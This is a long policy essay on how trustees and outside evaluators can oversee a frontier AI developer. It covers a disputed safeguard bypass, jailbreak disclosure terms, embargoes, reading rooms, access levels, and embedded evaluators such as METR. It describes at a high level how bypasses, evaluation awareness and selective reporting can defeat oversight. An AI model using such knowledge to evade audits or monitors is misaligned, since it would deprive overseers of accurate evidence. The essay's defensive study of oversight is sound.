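Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international disclosure standards, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed because the researchers had asked for help that defenders need every day. Her judgement supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose her to review the report.

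Anthropic produced a partial fix by June 30. Its new classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. So a partial repair was possible, and Sacks had a point that Anthropic could have acted sooner. But Anthropic's comparison with other models is stronger evidence about what an attacker gained from the bypass than anything the government has made public.

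### Whether an embargo procedure would have helped

Amazon told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreement on how to grade a bypass, how long the developer had to respond or which officials should hear about it.

Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a severity scale for cyber bypasses. Anthropic proposes five levels, based on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. Graders may raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

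The Amazon bypass would probably have scored low on this scale. But Anthropic helped write the scale after the dispute, and officials might have scored the bypass differently if they feared it would unlock more than the researchers had shown. An independent grader would have been more persuasive than a shared scale.

A disclosure procedure might have given Anthropic a written report and a few days to test it, instead of 90 minutes. The repair took about two weeks, so a 30-day embargo could have been long enough. But an embargo on a bypass leaves the public using a model that someone already knows how to misuse, and that was the government's objection. A workable agreement would need a temporary measure, such as sending the affected requests to a weaker model while engineers fix the flaw.

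Even then, the government could have ignored the agreement. Officials already distrusted Anthropic, partly because it had added about 50 organisations to the Mythos access list after the administration approved 111. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. An embargo procedure would probably have slowed the decision and improved the evidence behind it, but it may not have kept the model online.

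### What an overseer needs while a flaw is open

For flaws in other companies' software, the invented trustees can do most of their work from a register that leaves out the technical details. It should list, for each flaw:

- its severity, and who rated it
- when the model found it, when the company reported it and when the embargo ends
- who has to repair it
- whether attackers are known to be using it
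- any extension, with the reason

The number of open flaws doesn't show how severe or old they are, or whether they have been reported. Forty flaws might all be a week old and already with a maintainer, while two critical ones might have gone unreported for 200 days. Totals can also fall for innocent reasons. Anthropic lowered three of its figures in November, mainly because many of its reports were duplicates.

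The source of a severity rating matters too. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of outside firms 88% of the time, but the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of its 302 critical ratings. A trustee who saw only Claude's ratings would think the backlog more serious than the firms did.

Overseers need more detail about a weakness in the developer's own security, because they may have to judge whether the company can protect its weights. In April 2026, outsiders accessed the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. A director who heard only of "one access incident, now closed" couldn't tell whether the intruders had used the model or come close to copying it. The director should learn what the intruders reached and how long they had access, and can leave the exact route to a security specialist.

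When someone bypasses a model's safeguards, the trustees need to know what the model then did, whether other public models do the same, how often the fix works and how much it hinders ordinary users. They don't need the prompts used in the bypass. If management and the finder disagree about severity, the trustees can choose an expert to read the report for them.

### The risk of telling more people

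A leaked hint about a flaw may be enough for an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build a working attack from the public notice of a patched flaw without human help. In one case this took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An unpatched flaw has no such notice, but the name of the product and the type of mistake would still narrow an attacker's search. The register could describe the owner as "a maker of office software" until the patch is released.

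Overseers could also trade on what they know. In 2016 the security company MedSec took its findings about St. Jude Medical's heart devices to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then published its claims. A trustee who learned in confidence of a severe flaw in a listed company's product could secretly bet against that company's shares. US insider-trading law can cover this even if the trustee has no connection with the company, because the trustee would be misusing information entrusted to them.

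To prevent insider trading, companies often give insiders a list of shares they may not trade, but a list given to overseers would reveal which companies had unpatched flaws. It would be safer to require overseers to clear all their trades in advance, or to hold only broad funds while they serve.

### When an embargo becomes concealment

Confidentiality with no end date can protect a developer's reputation long after it has stopped protecting the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Anthropic's programme for bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bars participants from disclosing even resolved bypasses without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper also says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal bypass,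 with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Both authors find and report bypasses themselves, so they would benefit from better terms for researchers. Still, Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses shows that looser terms are workable. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected developers, and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic.

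Embargoes can also keep findings from official supervisors. Glasswing partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for this, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

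Missed deadlines are another warning sign. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings in Anthropic's ledger that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic may have granted extensions, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. An overseer should be able to see the reason for each delay.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to protect prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each bypass, tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and publish how long repairs take. Parts of this system already exist. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic,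 Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security team for important open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

The law sets some reporting deadlines, but mostly for flaws that have already been exploited or led to an incident. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. Signatories of the EU's AI Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

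None of these deadlines would ordinarily apply to the flaw in the invented file, because no attacker has used it and nobody has been hurt. Nor would they ordinarily apply to a bypass that only a researcher has tried. The trustees can set their own limit by agreeing with the company that every embargo on a finding has an end date, and that management must send them written reasons before extending an embargo.

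## Need-to-know rules and secure reading rooms

Even after the software's maker has fixed the flaw in the invented file, the trustees will have no reason to learn exactly where it was, so the company can refuse to tell them under the need-to-know rule. Under this rule, a person may see a piece of information only if someone with authority over it decides that the person needs it for a particular task. Even a trustee who has passed a background check and signed a confidentiality agreement has no claim to a document that the task doesn't require.

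The need-to-know rule mostly works for employees. METR sorts its own information into six levels of sensitivity and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model. An engineer who has to repair a safety filter can say which files the repair requires. If a manager wrongly refuses access to one of them, the repair fails and somebody notices.

Overseers don't get that warning. The trustees are checking whether the company has missed or hidden something, so they can't list the relevant documents beforehand or ask for a transcript they have never heard of. If the company leaves out the one alarming transcript, the trustees approve the release and everyone believes the review went well.

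### Who decides what the overseer needs

The company's managers know the files best, but they are also the people under review. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the hundreds of pages his company publishes about its models: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Even honest people can leave out important results. A tester who thought a strange result unimportant in March will probably still think so in June, when choosing what to show the trustees.

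Overseers who decide for themselves what they need to see avoid that conflict of interest, but they may ask for too little because they don't know what exists, or for everything because they can't tell what matters. For example, trustees who demanded a model's weights just to be thorough would create a serious security risk without learning anything.

A neutral third party could see the whole file and tell each side what it needs to know. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest such an intermediary for model evaluations. They warn that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would also be one more person with access to everything, and so an obvious target for thieves.

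The company and the trust could instead agree on a rule before testing starts, such as "The trustees may read every transcript behind a score within ten points of the threshold." Managers can't change the rule after seeing an awkward result, but they could still influence which scores fall within the ten points. A fixed rule also leaves out evidence that nobody foresaw. Few people writing such a rule in 2024 would have thought to include messages between AI agents, which were later central to the Hugging Face investigation.

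The best arrangement combines these approaches. A fixed rule sets the minimum that trustees see, and they can ask for anything else. If managers object to sharing a document, they have to persuade a neutral third party, who reads it and decides within a few days.

### Testing an index of withheld items

The trustees could also ask for an index of everything the company has kept back, giving each document's date, length and type and the reason for withholding it. American courts have required something similar since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a federal appeals court told government agencies to itemise the records they refuse to release and justify each refusal.

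An index entry such as "Various safety material, sensitive" is almost worthless to a trustee because it is so vague. If the entry instead reads "Transcript 412, virology test, 14 pages, two withheld from one trustee under export controls", a trustee can ask which control applies.

Even a detailed index can be incomplete, and the trustees can't tell by reading it. They need to compare it with a record kept for another purpose, such as the logs of the computers that ran the tests. Suppose the company has left 5% of its test runs off the index. An expert who picks 60 runs at random from the logs and looks for each one in the index has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). If the company has left out only one run among thousands, the expert will almost certainly miss it.

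Sometimes even the index is sensitive. An entry for a classified report might reveal that a government had tested the model for a particular weapon. In the 1970s the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it held records about a secret salvage ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, and courts have accepted such answers since. The company could give the full index to a third party with suitable clearance and blank out the sensitive entry for the trustees, who would still know that an entry existed.

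### Five ways to show material without handing it over

The means of access in this table run from weakest to strongest.

| | What an overseer can check | What could leak | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence described | Little beyond the conclusion | Some staff time |
| Supervised reading | Whether the documents support the summary | Whatever the reader remembers or notes down | A secure room, an escort and the reader's time |
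| Live questioning of the model | Whether the model responds to new questions as the testers reported | New hazardous answers | Engineers, computing time and someone to screen the answers |
| Deeper technical access on the developer's machines | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | The model's design and ways round its safeguards | Weeks of specialist work |
| Placement inside the company | Whether the company left something out or broke its own rules | Training methods and anything the evaluator overhears | Desks, accounts and constant staff attention |

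A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross the company's threshold for automated research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

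After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trustee who had seen only the public sentence would have had no reason to ask about the threshold. Anyone who relies on a summary should at least request the estimate, its range and the best argument against the conclusion.

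Supervised reading in a secure room reduces this dependence on the summary's author, but strict rules can make the reading useless. In 2016 members of the German parliament could read drafts of a trade agreement with the United States at a ministry in Berlin, under guard, without phones and for two hours at a time. They couldn't discuss the details with outside experts. That May, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the negotiating texts. Nobody has shown that the leak came from a reading room, and guarding readers doesn't stop someone from copying the documents elsewhere.

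A trustee who reads transcripts should be able to bring a biologist, search the files, come back the next day and take notes that stay in the room. The biologist makes the reading worthwhile but also raises the risk, because an expert will remember a laboratory procedure far better than a trustee with no training in biology. The company can reduce this risk by vetting the biologist carefully and showing the most hazardous passages to one expert instead of five trustees.

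Live questioning lets the biologist try something the testers never thought of. It works only if the biologist questions the version the developer releases, and the developer could substitute a weaker one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The trustees would still need a way to verify that the identifier belongs to the model they are shown.

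### Charnock's three access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into model access, information and time, and combine these into three levels. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask questions with safeguards off and read the chain of thought | Train it further on the evaluator's data and see the probability of each possible next word | Inspect and change its internal activity |
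| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or when a release depends on the evaluation |

Level 2 makes tests more precise as well as deeper. An evaluator with ordinary access has to ask a question many times to learn how often the model gets it right, but one who can see the probabilities can often estimate this from a single attempt. Further training can also bring out abilities that the developer taught the model not to show.

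But researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's internal design. At Level 3 an evaluator might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, and judge Level 2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried Level 3 access to the internals of a closed model, so the claim that such access gives the most accurate results rests largely on work with openly available models.

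They believe their levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, with Level 1 as the minimum for companies that have signed it, but they acknowledge that the Code can be read differently. Either way, the Code's figure of 20 business days for most evaluations is a useful benchmark. Outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 got about a week, which leaves little time to read documents, design new tests or rerun failed ones.

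The hypothetical trustees don't fit any one level. They can't use word probabilities, and Level 1 access to the model would be enough for their biologist. But to decide whether the company may release the model, they need the transcripts, which appear only at Level 3. Charnock and colleagues allow a company to offer different levels of model access and information. If the company limited its trustees to Level 1 for both, they would have little more than its own assurances about the tests.

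### Privacy for the evaluator

Most writing on access is about protecting the developer, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need protection too. They describe a privacy problem as one in which one side wants to know something the other wants to keep secret, and call it mutual when this is true in both directions.

Evaluators have secrets to protect, most obviously their test questions. If a developer records the questions, they could end up in its next model's training data. For this reason, when OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the test's creators used only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

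The scoring method can also need protection. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the conditions of the official US emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer might not need such software, because it runs the model and usually knows when an evaluation is taking place.

The developer also has a legitimate reason to watch, since it needs to know that the evaluator isn't misusing a model without safeguards. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep records of their questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner, might eventually solve the problem. But in an early demonstration, the evaluator could run only standard tests and had to learn the model's architecture, and both sides had to be online at once.

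Evaluators can also benefit from telling the developer about their methods. After an early test of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can provide much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators who keep their methods private may waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they keep their independence.

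The same conflict arises in a reading room, where the company has good reasons, including export law, to log who opens which file. But a manager who reads the log can see which transcripts worry the trustees and prepare an answer before they ask anything. The company's security officer could keep the log and open it to managers only if there is evidence of a leak. The biologist's questions to the model should have the same protection.

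### Precedents from lawsuits, mergers and weapons inspections

Software companies in lawsuits often have to show their source code to a competitor's experts. Under a model order that the federal court in Northern California publishes, the experts read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection. They may print only limited portions, and the owner may watch them only to prevent copying.

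Information can still leak after the experts leave the room. During a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's lawyers did not fully redact an expert report that described Apple's confidential licence terms, then put it where Samsung employees could read it. In 2014 a judge ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million in costs. An AI developer should therefore check the biologist's report for hazardous details as carefully as it guards the transcripts.

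Secrecy rules can also keep a reviewer's findings from the public. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the code of its DNA-analysis program. Adams found that the program dropped some data without notice to its users. The laboratory defended the program. The court's protective order kept Adams from discussing the problem publicly until 2017, when the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift it. The terms of an overseer's access should specify beforehand which conclusions the overseer may share.

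Rival companies planning a merger use "clean teams" because competition law limits what they can tell each other before the deal closes, but each wants to know whether the deal makes sense. A clean team is a small group, often consultants or employees with no role in pricing or sales, that sees both companies' confidential figures and gives managers only a combined result. This protects competition, as well as each company if the deal collapses.

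Clean teams fail when managers bypass them. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early, partly because Altice had received detailed commercial information without any confidentiality agreement. Clean teams suit evaluators who work for several AI developers, because they would separate the people who see one company's training methods from those who test its competitors.

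Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 face a problem much closer to the trustees'. They must check that a site isn't making chemical weapons, but the site may also hold unrelated military or industrial secrets. Under the treaty's "managed access" rules for short-notice inspections, the host country may cover equipment, remove papers and limit sample analysis to checking for particular chemicals. A country that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

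AI developers should take on the same obligation. A company that withheld a transcript would then have to give the trustees another way to answer their question, such as an automated search that reports only how many transcripts mention a listed pathogen.

Managed access is largely untested in the inspections it was designed for. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country requested a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at another's site. The wider inspection system also failed in Syria, which joined in 2013. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the weapons Syria had declared, but they kept finding gaps in the declaration, and international investigators later concluded that Syria had used sarin in 2017.

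### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the developer can look for what the list leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

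Anthropic immediately committed to this. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The others were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing development at the frontier.

Six METR employees have begun work at Anthropic, where they can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. OpenAI's November agreements cover four evaluators, including Apollo Research, which had written in September that it was taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

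Anthropic's evaluators may see much more than they may publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, and EconoTimes reported that the company can require redactions. METR's first publication under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), confirmed both reports. METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

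Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That could be a safety concern, since faster rivals may take less care, but a company protecting its lead would also want to remove this information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

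The redactions in the October assessment went further than those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the pilot report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In the October assessment, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so readers who can't see it have little basis for forming their own view. Anthropic's trustees should ask for METR's full report.

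Some critics think that embedding evaluators achieves little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant auditing a company would have to avoid such ties.

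Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, whereas bank supervisors have legal powers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent, but a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company keeps it. But legal powers don't stop supervisors from growing too close to the companies they oversee. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they worked in. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is evidence that it can still disagree with the company, but it hasn't been tested on a disagreement that could stop a release.

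Evaluators with this much access are also attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole its access key in March, and that two months later someone tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, and METR increased its spending on security. Keeping the evaluators on Anthropic's equipment reduces this risk because the files don't have to leave the company.

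### The auditors due by December 31

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they accepted four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding".

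On December 3, the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the month, each must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They face no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

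Little is publicly known about what these auditors will see, what they must keep secret or who will read their findings. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, so the company may count its existing evaluators as auditors under the accord. Another company could hire a firm in December, show it a written summary and say it had met the deadline.

The contracts will therefore matter more than the date. An auditor should insist on the right to choose its own samples, interview employees without a manager present, and publish a statement if the company refuses it something important. It should also report directly to the board, because otherwise the managers under review would decide which findings the directors see.

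### A procedure for the six items

The invented company could now agree on the following terms with its trustees. They would apply from 20 business days before the planned release.

| Item | What the trustees get | How they see it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The full reasoning and the best argument against it | Their own copies |
| Scores | Every result, with its margin of error and the figures for people without the model | Their own copies, through accounts that the company can close |
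| Test method | Everything, except that the Canadian trustee doesn't see questions containing controlled technology | An outline to keep, and the questions in the reading room |
| Transcripts | A random sample and every borderline case, with controlled passages removed for the Canadian | The reading room, with a biologist whom the trustees choose |
| Software flaw | Its severity, the date of the report to the maker, and the end of the embargo | A line in the register, which a security expert checks |
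| Weights | No copy | Two days of supervised questioning by the biologist, on the company's machines |

The company also gives the trustees an index of anything it has withheld, and an expert compares the index with the computer logs for them. If the company refuses a request, the neutral third party has two business days to rule on the refusal. The release waits for the answer, so managers gain nothing by delaying. If a law forbids the disclosure, the third party can't override the law but can check that the company has applied it only to the pages it covers.

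The transcripts will take the most time. Suppose there are 2,000 of them and the testers wrongly marked 20 dangerous answers as harmless. If the biologist reads 280 at random, she or he has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. At 15 minutes each, the reading takes 70 hours, or almost nine working days. If the testers made only two such mistakes, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 26%, so the biologist should also read every case that the testers found hard to mark.

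Any trustee may read alongside the biologist, subject to the export rules. Notes stay in the room. Before the biologist reports to all five trustees, a reviewer who took no part in the tests removes any detail that would help someone make a weapon, but may not change any conclusion. The biologist agrees not to work for a competing developer for a year.

The procedure's weakest point is that it depends on the company's own records. A manager who suspects that a test would go badly can decide not to run it, so it won't appear in the index, the logs or the reading room. The biologist might think of the missing test and try it during the two days with the model. Otherwise, the trustees will probably learn of the omission only if an employee tells them.
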